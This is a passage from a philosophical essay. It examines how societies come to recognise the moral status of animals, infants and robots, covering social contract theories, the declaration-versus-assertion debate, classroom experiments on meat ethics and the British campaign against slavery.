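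This does make the pigs' position less secure, since their suffering affects the practice only as far as people care about it. If nobody in the village cared, $b$ would be 0 and the threshold would be 87.5%. Above that level, people would keep sparing pigs purely to win each other's approval. They wouldn't be recognising the pigs' moral status, since they could be just as careful with a statue for the same reason.

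Pigs also can't retaliate. According to Pomona College's notes on Hume, he expected victims of theft to start taking things in return, which gives people a reason not to steal. If a farmer mistreats a pig, other people have to object on its behalf, although they may lose a friend and gain nothing. It is therefore unclear whether an agreement for mutual advantage could ever cover pigs.

Newborn children can't retaliate or take part in the practice either, and yet in most societies today their recognition is about as secure as anyone's. They are protected because many adults care about them enough to look after them whatever the neighbours do. Fewer people care that much about pigs, so pigs' protection depends more on a convention or norm. If that is right, people who moved to a place where nobody cared how pigs lived would often give up their concern for pigs, but very few would stop caring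 about babies.

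## Social contract accounts of who is recognised

Philosophers distinguish between actual, tacit and hypothetical agreements. Villagers would make an actual agreement to protect their pigs if they held a meeting and signed a pledge. The agreement would be tacit if they never discussed the matter as a group but, over years of complaints and concessions, settled on terms that each of them kept to as long as the others did. It would be hypothetical if they did neither, but a philosopher argued that reasonable people in their position *would* agree to protect pigs.

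An actual or tacit agreement really happens, so it could explain how a society came to recognise the moral status of pigs. A hypothetical agreement never happens, so it can't have led people to recognise that status, though it might show that they ought to. Any kind of agreement can also protect pigs without recognising their moral status. If villagers agree to protect pigs only to stop quarrelling with one another, for example, the rule keeps the pigs safe but exists for the villagers' sake.

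### An actual contract

Suppose the villagers sign a pledge that reads "We hereby agree that pigs count from today." This is a joint declaration, since each signatory takes on a duty by saying that she has it. It avoids Gorr's objection about authority, because each villager has the authority to bind herself. But she can bind only herself, so the pledge doesn't bind villagers who refuse to sign or children born later, whereas the reasons that come with moral status are supposed to bind everyone. The signatories also owe their duties to each other, so those duties would end if they all agreed to cancel the pledge, whatever happened to the pigs afterwards.

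In his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract*, Hume raised the problem of people who never agreed to the social contract. Followers of John Locke held that a government has authority because its subjects consented to it. Hume replied that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation, and that hardly any subjects remember consenting. Some people argued that subjects consent by staying in the country. Hume thought this was like saying that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea.

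Hume also argued that promising itself depends on a convention. Sugden (2019) explains in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* that Hume counted keeping promises among the practices that make up justice, along with leaving people in possession of their things and transferring those things by consent, and thought all three needed explaining. The words "I promise" bind a speaker only among people who already treat them as binding, so no promise could have created the first practice of promising. Hume therefore described respect for possessions as a convention that arises "without the interposition of a promise". Tsohatzidis and Gouvea found the same circularity in Searle's theory of declarations.

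Hume thought that a promise adds little even where people can make one. If someone asks why he should keep his promise to obey the government, the answer is that society couldn't survive if people broke their word. But society couldn't survive without obedience either, so that is already a reason to obey, without the promise. The pledge about pigs has a similar weakness. A villager who asks why she should keep it might be told that people need to rely on each other's word, which has nothing to do with pigs. Or she might be told that crates hurt pigs, which would be a reason to avoid crates even if nobody had signed.

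### Harman's tacit bargain

In 1975 the American philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that morality rests on agreements that nobody has to state. People in a group come to intend to act in certain ways, each on the understanding that the others intend the same. His *Justice and Moral Bargaining* describes all of morality as conventions that result from "continual tacit bargaining and adjustment". For example, a woman who thinks her neighbours take too much from her may stop lending them tools. If they then start to return things on time, she may lend to them again, and the terms between them will have changed without anyone proposing new ones.

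Harman thought this explained a puzzling feature of ordinary morality. Most people think it would be wrong for a doctor to kill one healthy patient in order to save five others with his organs, although five lives are at stake against one. More generally, people think the duty not to harm others is much stricter than the duty to help them. Harman explained this by what different people stand to gain:

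1. Anyone can suffer harm, so rich and poor, strong and weak all gain from a strict rule against harming people.
2. A strict rule requiring people to help would mostly benefit the poor and weak, and the rich and strong would pay for it.
3. The rich and strong therefore resist that rule, while the poor and weak hold out for some help in return for their cooperation.
4. The two sides settle on a strict duty not to harm and a much weaker duty to help.

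Harman's explanation isn't the only one. People might object to killing the patient because the doctor would be using him as a supply of organs, and they might still object if everyone were equally rich and strong. Researchers could test Harman's account against this one by comparing societies to see whether the duty to help is stricter where power is more equal.

In *Harman's Moral Relativism*, the philosopher Loren Lomasky credits Harman with stating his view carefully and restricting it to one class of moral judgments. He raised a different objection in a later reply to Harman, arguing that anyone who learned that the duty to help was weak only because the rich had refused to concede more would probably stop thinking that it ought to be weak. He found it odd that exposing the foundation of a moral rule should make people doubt the rule. This is a problem if Harman is trying to explain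 what makes the rule binding, but much less of a problem if he is explaining how people came to hold it, since people are often unhappy to learn where their beliefs came from.

Harman says that we can judge another society's institutions by our own principles, and use some of our principles to criticise others we hold. In his view, a society's arrangements can therefore be unjust even when they fit the principles it accepts. He can condemn a slave society, but only from within some other agreement.

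Pigs can't bargain for better terms, but people who care about them can do it for them, by complaining at dinner, refusing to visit a farmer or making trouble at a shareholders' meeting. Others will give way more easily when they lose little by it, so one would expect a society to adopt modest rules about cages and slaughter well before it gave up meat. This fits Faunalytics' results on American voters, who preferred stronger welfare regulation to public money for cultivated meat. Those results aren't strong evidence for Harman's account, though, because voters who cared about pigs a little and never bargained with anyone might answer the same way.

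Tacit bargaining could plausibly explain how conduct and expectations change, but it explains less about why anyone thinks pigs matter for their own sake. A farmer who stops keeping pigs in crates to placate his sister has made a concession to her. She already cared about the pigs, and her concern didn't come from a bargain.

### Having nothing to offer

The philosopher David Gauthier asked what rational people would agree to if each cared only about her own interests. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that such people would accept limits on what they may do to each other, because everyone does better when everyone observes them. He called this gain the cooperative surplus. Philosophers call such theories "justice as mutual advantage".

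Suppose ten farmers who work together produce 100 more sacks of grain than they would separately, so that each takes home ten extra sacks. If they admit an eleventh person who can't work, and share equally with him, each gets just over nine. The argument for leaving pigs out has the same structure:

1. The rules of morality are those that rational, self-interested people would agree to.
2. Such a person accepts a limit on her own conduct only if she gets something for it that she couldn't get otherwise.
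3. Pigs can't work with people by agreement, and they can't agree to hold back from harming people.
4. Pigs do supply meat, but people can take the meat without the pigs' consent.
5. So a rule that protected pigs would cost people something and gain them nothing.
6. So rational, self-interested people wouldn't agree to it.

Being dangerous could help a being gain recognition, since people might make concessions to stop it from hurting them. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, points out that someone who refrains from theft and murder makes a kind of contribution to everyone else. But someone too weak to hurt anybody can't offer this either. The argument therefore excludes pigs and also some human beings, such as people with very severe disabilities from birth. Gauthier accepted this, and Sugden quotes his admission that animals, the unborn and people with such disabilities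 "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, quotes Gauthier, who advised readers to trust the theory if their moral intuitions conflicted with this conclusion.

If the theory implies that a severely disabled child has no claim on anyone, most people would sooner reject the theory than accept that conclusion. The implication seems a good reason to think one of the premises is false. It is most likely the first, because that premise assumes from the start that only the interests of people who can bargain determine what morality requires.

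Hume had described a similar case in 1751, that of a species of rational creatures living among humans but too weak ever to resist them or make them feel their resentment. He thought that the "laws of humanity" would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would owe them no justice and they could own no property. Sugden warns against reading the duty of humanity as a lesser kind of duty. For Hume, a father's duty to look after his children also comes from humanity, and Sugden thinks it safe to assume that Hume regarded it as no less strict than the duty to repay a debt. Hume distinguished the two duties by their causes. He thought that people feel for a hungry child directly, but care about repaying debts only because they see the value of the general practice.

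If Hume is right, the creatures' inability to bargain excludes them from justice but not from people's moral concern, which would come from sympathy. The mutual advantage account would then explain property and promises well enough, but not why people think that a child or a pig matters for its own sake.

Hume also saw that people misjudge who is powerless. He wrote that Europeans in the Americas had been tempted to imagine that they had the same power over the native peoples as humans would have over his weak creatures, and had thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". But the native peoples could trade, make treaties and fight. A group that judges for itself who has something to offer may exclude people who have a great deal to offer.

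### Vanderschraaf's repeated game

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf defends justice as mutual advantage and thinks it doesn't have to leave out the vulnerable, by which he means people who can't contribute to the surplus from cooperation. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), he argues that his opponents have assumed a "Contribution Requirement" that only people who can and do contribute may have a share. He drops this assumption and uses a game to show that self-interested people could share with everyone.

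Eriksson describes the version of the game in the 2019 book *Strategic Justice*. People play an indefinite number of rounds, each with a new partner and randomly assigned roles. The provider produces a good and decides how to divide it. An active partner can reject the offer, which destroys the good for both of them. An inactive partner, perhaps one who is ill, can do nothing, so the provider can keep everything. People who are sometimes providers are inactive at other times, but some people are always inactive.

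The threat of worse treatment from other people later stops a provider from cheating an inactive partner. A person becomes "guilty" by offering an innocent partner less than half. Providers offer half to innocent partners and nothing to guilty ones. Active partners accept offers from innocent providers and reject any offer from a guilty one, however generous. Someone who is always inactive never makes an offer, so she never becomes guilty, and every provider has a reason to give her half.

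Sugden uses a simpler game to explain when such a practice can last. He based it on a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, in which workers took up a collection for anyone too sick or injured to work. In each period, one worker chosen at random is sick, and the others decide whether to contribute. A worker who skips a collection he ought to support loses his "good standing" until he next contributes to one. If he falls sick in the meantime, he gets nothing. Sugden then adds vulnerable members, who fall sick as often as anyone else and can never contribute, but always count as in good standing.

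He concludes that the practice can sustain itself if the game is likely enough to continue and the vulnerable are not too large a share of the group. A rough formula shows why. Let $N$ be the size of the group and $m$ the number of others who can contribute when a particular able worker is sick. Each contribution costs the giver $k$ and is worth $g$ to the sick worker, and $q$ is the chance that there will be another period. A worker who skips a collection saves $k$, but he runs a risk of $q/N$ that he will be the next to fall sick, in which case he loses $mg$. Ignoring the small chance that he falls sick again before he regains his good standing, he does better to contribute if

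$$k < \frac{q\,m\,g}{N}$$

In a group of 20 with four vulnerable members, $m$ is 15. If $k$ is 1, $g$ is 2 and $q$ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 1.35, so every able worker contributes, even when the sick person can never repay him. If ten members are vulnerable, $m$ is 9 and the right-hand side falls to 0.81. Able workers then do better by not contributing, and the practice collapses.

So self-interested people can keep up a practice that protects the vulnerable, but Eriksson objects that they have no reason to choose it. In the group with four vulnerable members, an able worker gains an average of 0.55 per period compared with having no collections. If the able workers held collections only for each other, he would gain 0.75, because he would contribute less often and receive just as much when sick. This practice would also sustain itself. People who are often inactive have reason to want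 a rule that covers inactivity, but they have no such reason to cover people who will always be inactive if they can tell who those people are, as Eriksson thinks they usually can.

Vanderschraaf considers the unlucky case of a provider whose partners are always inactive. She still gains from a rule of sharing with everyone, as long as she is inactive herself more than about 29% of the time. Eriksson replies that the hard case is the partner who is always inactive, not the provider.

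Van Schoelandt distinguishes three objections that critics of mutual advantage conflate: that it *can't* protect the vulnerable, that it doesn't *guarantee* their protection, and that it *probably* won't protect them. The game counters only the first, by showing that such protection is possible. This result is useful but far from explaining why a society protects anyone, since, as Eriksson notes, the right punishments can get self-interested people to do almost anything.

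Eriksson reads Vanderschraaf as assuming that the players are purely self-interested, but Van Schoelandt quotes him as saying that he doesn't presuppose that people have only egoistic preferences. If the players care about the vulnerable, their concern explains why they would choose the more generous rule, which covers the vulnerable. The game then explains only how the players keep each other to that rule.

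In Sugden's own explanation, no agreement for mutual advantage would ever start between a person who can give help and a person who can't. But once able workers have a practice of helping each other, the mental step from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can" is small. People may also find it inhumane to turn away a neighbour who, through no fault of her own, can't meet the entry requirements. Once the wider rule is in place, people resent anyone who skips a collection and come to see contributing as a moral duty. Eriksson suggests an evolutionary variant, in which people tended to share with everyone because working out who would never be able to repay them wasn't worth the effort.

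Neither explanation extends easily to pigs. People can easily tell a pig from a sick neighbour, so they could leave pigs out without losing anything. Vanderschraaf worried in 2011 that without the Contribution Requirement his theory might be too inclusive, since it might require people to extend justice to embryos and some animals. He later argued that communities would probably limit membership to humans, because that boundary is so easy to notice. If he is right, his theory protects beings according to which side of an obvious boundary they fall on, and a boundary that excluded foreigners would be just as easy to notice.

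The game also poorly explains for whose sake the vulnerable are protected. Van Schoelandt observes that they might receive the benefits of justice without being owed them. A provider in Vanderschraaf's game gives half to an inactive woman because other people will punish him if he doesn't. If he cheats her, the theory gives them a reason to punish him, but it doesn't follow that he has wronged *her*.

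### Carruthers on infants and animals

Some defenders of mutual advantage argue that the vulnerable do contribute, for example by giving love to the people who look after them. Eriksson finds this unattractive because it would make a disabled person's share depend on being lovable to somebody with resources. It would also leave out anyone whose parents had died and who had no one else.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *The Animals Issue* that all human beings have moral standing, including infants and senile old people, and that no animals do. He thinks of morality as a set of rules that rational agents would choose for living together. Only rational agents have a say in these rules, which seems to leave infants in the same position as pigs, but Carruthers gives two reasons for treating them differently.

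One reason to give all humans standing, whether or not they are rational, is to avoid a slippery slope. Human abilities differ by degree, so requiring rationality would leave endless room for dispute and abuse at the boundary. The line between humans and animals is much clearer. The other reason is social stability. Most people care as deeply about their babies and ageing parents as about anything, and they wouldn't put up with rules that left those relatives unprotected. Rational agents who wanted a peaceful society would therefore give all humans standing. On this view, people can still criticise cruelty to animals because it may upset animal lovers or reveal a bad character, but it doesn't violate any right of the animal's.

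The need for stability plausibly explains why infants are so secure, since a government that stopped protecting them would face a revolt. But parents would revolt only because they already think their babies matter, so the need for stability can't explain why they think so.

Carruthers's argument from social stability also makes the exclusion of animals depend on what people happen to feel. In *Contractarianism Gone Wild*, Boonin-Vail challenges Carruthers's claim that his theory has a non-arbitrary basis for giving standing to all humans but not to animals. One suggestion in the debate that followed was that people choosing the rules would have to allow that they might find factory farming repugnant once they lived with it. Carruthers accepts that many people sympathise with animals and can easily come to believe that animal suffering has moral standing, though he calls this belief an illusion.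 But an illusion can threaten stability as much as a true belief. If most people cared about pigs as they care about babies, his argument would seem to give pigs standing too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument, by Carruthers and the philosopher Christopher Morris, that a person may reasonably opt out of any agreement that doesn't give enough moral status to her children and others she cares about. Philosophers disagree about whether this could give anyone a reason to protect a child for the child's own sake. A mother wants her son protected for his own sake, but the others agree to protect him to keep her in the agreement. If that were their only reason, they would be treating her son much as the man in the earlier example might treat a neighbour's dog.

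### Choosing without knowing one's species

Animal Ethics, an animal advocacy organisation, distinguishes who draws up a contract from whom it protects. Only beings who understand the terms can draw one up, but they could write rules that protect others. Whether they would do so depends on what they know and want.

The American philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know that they are human, but not whether they are rich or poor, talented or untalented, so they can't choose principles to suit their own position. Rawls also set aside people with disabilities severe enough to prevent them from cooperating in the usual way, and he said that no account of justice should be expected to cover every case of right and wrong.

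In the late 1990s the philosopher Mark Rowlands argued that Rawls's veil of ignorance should hide more. Rawls has people choose principles without knowing their own wealth or talents, because nobody deserves to be born with more of these than others and it would be unfair to let them shape the principles. But nobody deserves to be born human or rational either, so by Rawls's own reasoning the veil should hide these facts too. People who didn't know whether they would be humans or pigs would be unlikely to accept keeping pigs in crates, because they might have to live in one.

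In Rowlands's version of the contract, people choose rules without knowing what they will turn out to be. This version rightly gives toasters no protection. Nothing that happens to a toaster is bad for it, so people who might turn out to be toasters have no reason to protect them. But this means that the result depends largely on the capacity to suffer. The imagined choice derives rules for treating pigs from facts about pigs, and a defender of the properties approach could accept those rules without mentioning a contract.

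Critics have objected that nobody could have been a pig. Rowlands can reply that the veil is only a way of thinking about fairness, and that a person can ask what rules she would want if she had a pig's life without supposing that she might have had one. It is harder for him to explain why the veil should hide one's species. Biasing the rules against pigs is unfair only if people owe pigs fairness, and someone who denies that pigs have moral status won't accept that they do. Rawls's veil, which hides less, has a matching problem because it favours humans by letting everyone know that they are human, so both versions depend on a decision about who counts that is made before the contract.

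### Scanlon's trustees

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon held that an act is wrong if any set of principles that allowed it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. This test doesn't ask people to bargain or to forget who they are. People who want to live by it want to be able to justify their conduct to each other. A man who can't help or hurt anyone may still have an excellent reason to reject a principle that lets others starve him.

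A pig can't reject a principle, because it can't understand one. Scanlon considered whether a trustee could reject principles on its behalf. The trustee would judge a principle that allows crates from the pig's point of view, and object that a sow in a crate can't turn round. People would then have to justify crates to the trustee, and the lower price of bacon might not be a good enough reason.

Of all the contract accounts, the trustee account comes closest to recognising the pig for its own sake. The trustee speaks for the pig's interests, and her objection would be just as good if nobody were fond of pigs. But the account needs a way to decide which beings get trustees. The natural answer is those whose lives can go better or worse for them, which would include pigs and exclude objects such as toasters. Anyone who gives that answer has already decided which beings matter and why. Scanlon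 didn't insist that animals should have trustees. He also took seriously the possibility that an animal's pain gives people strong reasons not to cause it, but that these reasons fall outside what people owe to each other.

No society has appointed Scanlon's trustees or chosen its laws behind Rowlands's veil, so neither account explains how any real society came to recognise anyone. People can still use these ideas in argument, and an argument can change someone's mind without that person having agreed to anything. For example, a woman might ask her brother what he would say about keeping sows in crates if he had to speak for the sow, and he might find that he couldn't defend the practice.

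## How assertion, argument and protest spread recognition

A woman who asks her brother to defend sow crates is trying to change his mind by giving him reasons. Gorr argues that the performative view can't explain conversations like this. In her example, Don comes from a community where people treat robots kindly and disapprove of anyone who doesn't, while people in Susan's community regard robots as mere machines. On the performative view, each is right about their own community. Gorr argues that if Don wants Susan to treat robots kindly too, he can only tell her that his community has declared that robots matter. This gives Susan no reason to agree, and since a declaration can succeed without a justification, Don may not know why his community made it.

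Gorr doubts that people who make opposing declarations are having a debate. She thinks they are testing the limits of their authority, as Donald Trump did when he tried to overrule Congress on the result of the 2020 election. She finds this especially troubling for new technologies, because people from different cultures may need to agree on principles for them.

Her objection goes too far, because people can argue about what to declare. Members of parliament debate a bill before they vote on it, and parents give each other reasons for preferring one name to another. Coeckelbergh himself thinks a society should carefully discuss which words to use about animals and robots. He could say Don is giving Susan reasons to join him in treating robots as though they matter.

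It is harder to say what reasons Don could give Susan for adopting his community's practice. He might tell her that children who are kind to robots grow up kinder to people. That could be a good reason, but Susan could accept it and still think that robots don't matter for their own sake. If he told her that robots can suffer, and she believed him, she might well conclude that they do. But she would then have a reason not to kick a robot whether or not anyone in her community had declared anything. The performative view can therefore allow for moral argument, but then it is mostly the reasons, rather than the declaration, that explain why robots have moral status.

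### Moral claims as assertions

Gorr proposes that someone who says "Robots have moral status" is usually just asserting it, which fits how people behave in moral debates. Anyone who speaks the language can make an assertion, and anyone can join a moral debate, whereas most declarations can be made only by someone in a special position. People who make moral claims generally want to state their beliefs and convince others. They also expect to have to support their claims, because a hearer who doubts an assertion can ask what it is based on. Most think they are describing how things are, as Coeckelbergh acknowledges.

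These are good reasons to think that people mean to assert something when they talk about moral status, but what they assert could still be false. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that ordinary moral claims purport to describe objective values, and that they are all false because no such values exist.

Gorr's proposal also leaves open what would make the assertions true. "This bill is worth $20" is an assertion, but it is true only because people accept such bills as money. A defender of the strong version could agree with Gorr that "Dogs have moral status" is an assertion, then add that a community's acceptance makes it true. The defender could still claim that people create moral status together, but would have to give up the claim that each speaker is making a declaration.

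### "If fish have moral status"

Another way to test the declaration account is to put a moral claim inside a longer sentence. Philosophers usually trace this test to Peter Geach, who used it in the 1960s against theories on which calling an act wrong is merely a way of condemning it. An angler who is unsure about fish might reason as follows:

1. If fish have moral status, angling is wrong.
2. Fish have moral status.
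3. So angling is wrong.

When the angler says the first line, he neither declares nor asserts that fish have moral status, and he might go on to deny it. But "fish have moral status" must mean the same in both lines for the conclusion to follow. If someone says "If Tom is at the bank, he can get some cash" and then "Tom is at the bank", meaning a river bank, it doesn't follow that Tom can get cash.

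The test rules out any theory on which "fish have moral status" simply means that the speaker is conferring a status. Searle himself used an argument like Geach's against the theory that calling something "good" simply means commending it. The test is much less of a problem for his own account, which separates what an utterance says from the act the speaker performs with it. A tax adviser can say "If they are husband and wife, they can file a joint return" without marrying anybody, and "they are husband and wife" means the same as it would at a wedding. So the test does not rule out that the second line of the angler's reasoning is a declaration.

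But the test also raises the question of what the angler wants to know. On the strong version, he could find out whether fish have moral status by asking enough people what they accept. Most anglers troubled by the question would want to know about the fish themselves, not about what people accept.

### One utterance, two effects

Coeckelbergh can reply that an utterance may do more than one thing. He calls claims about moral status "at least also" performative, which allows them to be assertions as well. Gorr would agree that words about animals have changed how people treat them. She denies only that persuading people is the same as creating a fact by declaration.

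Declarations and assertions differ in what happens when the speaker is mistaken. An umpire's wrong call can still put a runner out, but people persuaded by a claim usually change their minds back when they learn it was false.

Gorr and Coeckelbergh disagree most directly about Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argued that an animal's suffering matters as much as a similar amount of human suffering, and he devoted two long chapters to what people do to animals in laboratories and on factory farms. Coeckelbergh calls the book's words politically performative, whereas Gorr credits its argument. The book appears to have worked by persuasion, since many readers who had given up eggs would presumably have started eating them again if they had found out that Singer had invented the conditions he described.

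Some readers say the book changed them. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, report that the primatologist Jane Goodall and Ingrid Newkirk, who co-founded the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, both say it made them vegetarians. But readers may not know whether the argument or the descriptions moved them, and the accounts of famous converts are weak evidence of how a society changed.

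The wider figures on animals are mixed. When the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether animals deserve the same rights as people, 25% agreed in 2008 and 32% in 2015. But 6% called themselves vegetarian in 1999 and only 4% in 2023. Britain banned sow stalls in 1999, and the European Union banned the barren battery cage for hens from 2012. Yet according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, world meat production has roughly tripled since 1975, while the human population has only doubled. Americans now eat less beef per person than in 1975 but more than twice as much chicken, which means many more animals, because one cow provides as much meat as over a hundred chickens.

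Gorr cites the growth in meat-eating as a reason to doubt that the moral status of animals is an institutional fact, at least compared with the value of a banknote. That seems right for farmed animals, and it means anyone who calls *Animal Liberation* a successful declaration has to explain what it created.

The figures can't measure how much of the change was due to Singer. In Britain, Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* (1964) had already led the government to set up a committee on the welfare of farmed animals, so some of the later laws might have come without him. Meat-eating might also have grown faster if Singer had never written his book. Researchers can, however, test the effect of an argument like his by giving it to some people and not others, then comparing what the two groups buy for lunch.

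### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer ran an experiment of this kind at the University of California, Riverside. Singer and Cokelet expected students who studied the ethics of eating meat to buy substantially less of it, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change. He had found earlier that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat morally bad but reported eating it about as often.

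The experiment involved 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. About half read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. They discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant and could watch an 11-minute video that included footage of farms. The other students did the same with an article by Singer on giving to charity. About a week later, 43% of the students assigned the article on meat agreed in an anonymous questionnaire that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

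The researchers also obtained the receipts for 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students, who didn't know that anyone would examine their receipts. Contrary to Schwitzgebel's prediction, students who had studied the ethics of eating meat bought less meat afterwards, while the others bought as much as before.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the experiment with 730 students. This time all of them read Rachels and discussed his article, but only half of the discussion groups watched the video. The comparison group consisted of 226 students who weren't taking any of the classes. In both experiments, the researchers looked separately at purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be full meals. The share of these that contained meat changed as follows:

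| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: studied charity | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| First experiment: studied meat | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| Second experiment: not in the classes | 52.0% | 53.0% |
| Second experiment: studied meat without the video | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| Second experiment: studied meat with the video | 51.4% | 36.7% |

About an hour of philosophy seems to have changed what students ate for at least several weeks. In the first experiment, the teaching assistants who taught the ethics of meat were all vegetarians, so students might have been copying people they liked. In the second, most of the assistants ate meat, and their students cut down on meat by about as much as the vegetarians' students did.

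Whether Rachels's argument caused the change is less clear. In the second experiment, the video made no detectable difference to what students said they believed. But students who hadn't watched it cut their meat purchases by less, and for larger purchases the drop could have been due to chance. Across purchases of every size, meat fell from 30% to 25% of this group's purchases, which was only just statistically significant. The researchers had receipts for only 113 students, so they could easily have missed a real effect of this size or overestimated it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues conclude that the video probably wasn't necessary.

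The first experiment had weaknesses too. The researchers couldn't assign students to the groups entirely at random. They also sent students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant to compare what the two groups ordered, but only a third used it. In each group, about 10% of the voucher users chose a meal without meat. Among the students with enough receipts to tell, only one seemed to have become vegetarian. Most of the others had presumably cut down a little.

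The students' opinions were also weakly related to what they bought. In the first experiment, the correlation between thinking it unethical to eat factory-farmed meat and buying less meat was only 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect match. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the class could have worked through rational argument, emotion or social influence. Some students may have acted on a belief they already had, and others may have found ham less appetising.

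The lesson on charity is a reason not to expect too much from arguments in general. Students who read Singer's case against spending on luxuries were slightly less likely than the others to say they planned to avoid such spending. They may have resented the argument or realised how much they would have to give up. Californian students were perhaps already half-persuaded about meat, so a good argument was enough to get some of them to act.

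The students also seem to have influenced one another. At the end of each class in the second experiment, the teaching assistant invited students to pledge not to eat factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The assistant then left the room, and anyone who wanted to pledge drew an anonymous doodle on a sheet of paper. Overall, 39% pledged, but only 5% did in one group and 79% in another, although everyone had read the same article. One assistant reported that a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. The groups differed in other ways, but one would expect variation this large if many students were waiting to see what the rest would do.

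### Other arguments against meat

Several researchers have tested other ways of persuading people to eat less meat, but many relied on arguments unrelated to moral status. Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante taught economics students at Occidental College in Los Angeles about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that meat fell from about 58% of the students' purchases to about 54%, then slowly returned to about its earlier level by the end of the year. The Vegan Society's *Research briefing* on the same trial describes the effect as weaker after the first semester but still statistically significant for the whole year. In a later follow-up, the reduction was 5.6 percentage points and lasted three years.

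This is an impressive change in behaviour, but a student who gives up beef to protect the climate may care no more about cows than she did before.

Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues (2025), in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*, tested environmental and ethical arguments against eating meat. In Edinburgh, 39 people watched a video about either renewable energy or the environmental harm caused by animal farming, and then used a voucher at a café. About 73% of those who had learned about farming chose a meal without meat, compared with 29% of the others. In Cambridge, 102 students chose between a vegan meal and one with meat for a formal dinner. About a fifth of those who had watched a video on either the environment or the ethics of eating animals chose the vegan meal, and none of the comparison group did. But neither video had a statistically significant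 effect when the researchers analysed it separately, so the experiment provides little evidence about the ethical argument.

Other attempts failed. Rethink Priorities' *Effectiveness of a theory informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* describes a trial in which members of the American public watched a 20-minute film about the harms of meat to animals, health and the environment. Twelve days later, the researchers surveyed the participants, presenting the survey as a different study so that they wouldn't tailor their answers to please the researchers. The survey found no reduction in how much meat and other animal products they ate. In another trial, researchers handed out pamphlets about animal welfare at an American college and then tracked about 200,000 meals. Men ate slightly less poultry and fish that semester and women slightly less beef, but the researchers detected no overall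 long-term effect.

Hankins and colleagues also cite trials that changed what people knew or intended but not what they ate. The successful trials mostly involved students who had spent most of an hour on the subject. An argument may need that much attention to work, and most people will never give it unless someone makes the subject hard to avoid.

Henry Spira, a schoolteacher and former union activist in New York, took an evening class with Singer in 1974. Two years later, he organised protests outside the American Museum of Natural History, where researchers were mutilating cats to study their sexual behaviour. The museum ended the experiments after more than a year of pickets and bad publicity. Singer's argument may have convinced Spira, but the argument alone probably would not have persuaded the museum to stop.

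### The British campaign against slavery

The campaign against slavery in the British Empire also began partly with an argument that convinced its own author. In 1785, Cambridge University held an essay competition on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. Thomas Clarkson, a student, entered mainly to win, and he did. On his way to London afterwards, he kept thinking that if his essay was true, somebody ought to end the slave trade. In 1787, he helped found a committee in London to campaign against it.

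Arguments worked much more slowly on people who profited from slavery. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their fellow Quakers a written protest against owning slaves, based on the principle that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. Quakers took morality very seriously and already accepted that principle, but their governing meeting in Philadelphia did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776.

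In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress*, the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2014) uses British abolition to argue that people with power over others tend to reason about morality in their own favour, and that argument alone rarely corrects this bias. A planter who heard that slavery was cruel could reply that his slaves were contented, that the Bible allowed it, or that abolition would ruin the country, and nothing obliged him to take the other side seriously. Anderson thinks people like him usually change only when others confront them with moral demands they can't ignore. She calls this contention, which includes petitions, boycotts, strikes and revolts as well as argument.

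The petitions showed how many people agreed with the campaigners. In 1792, Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade with about 390,000 signatures, in a country of roughly ten million people where very few could vote. People who signed let politicians and neighbours know what they thought, though their signatures added nothing to the case against slavery. This mattered because collective recognition depends on what people expect of each other. Someone who had privately hated the trade for years could now see that many of their neighbours did too.

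The sugar boycott brought the issue of slavery into people's homes. Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people had stopped buying West Indian sugar by the early 1790s. The petition organisers mostly collected men's signatures, but women usually bought the household's sugar, so they could join the boycott. A hostess who served tea without sugar had to explain why, and her guests might feel uncomfortable asking for some. The boycott attached a little blame to eating sugar, which nearly everybody had done without thinking.

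The petitions and the boycott did not immediately end the slave trade. In 1792, the House of Commons voted to abolish it gradually, but the House of Lords delayed the measure, and many politicians lost enthusiasm for reform as the French Revolution became more violent. Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Slavery itself continued in the colonies, where about 800,000 people were still enslaved in the early 1830s.

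### What enslaved people added

Anderson gives much of the credit to enslaved people themselves. In 1789, Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published an autobiography that sold well in Britain and described slavery from experience. Others resisted by escaping or rebelling. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, enslaved people began a revolt in 1791 that ended with the founding of Haiti in 1804.

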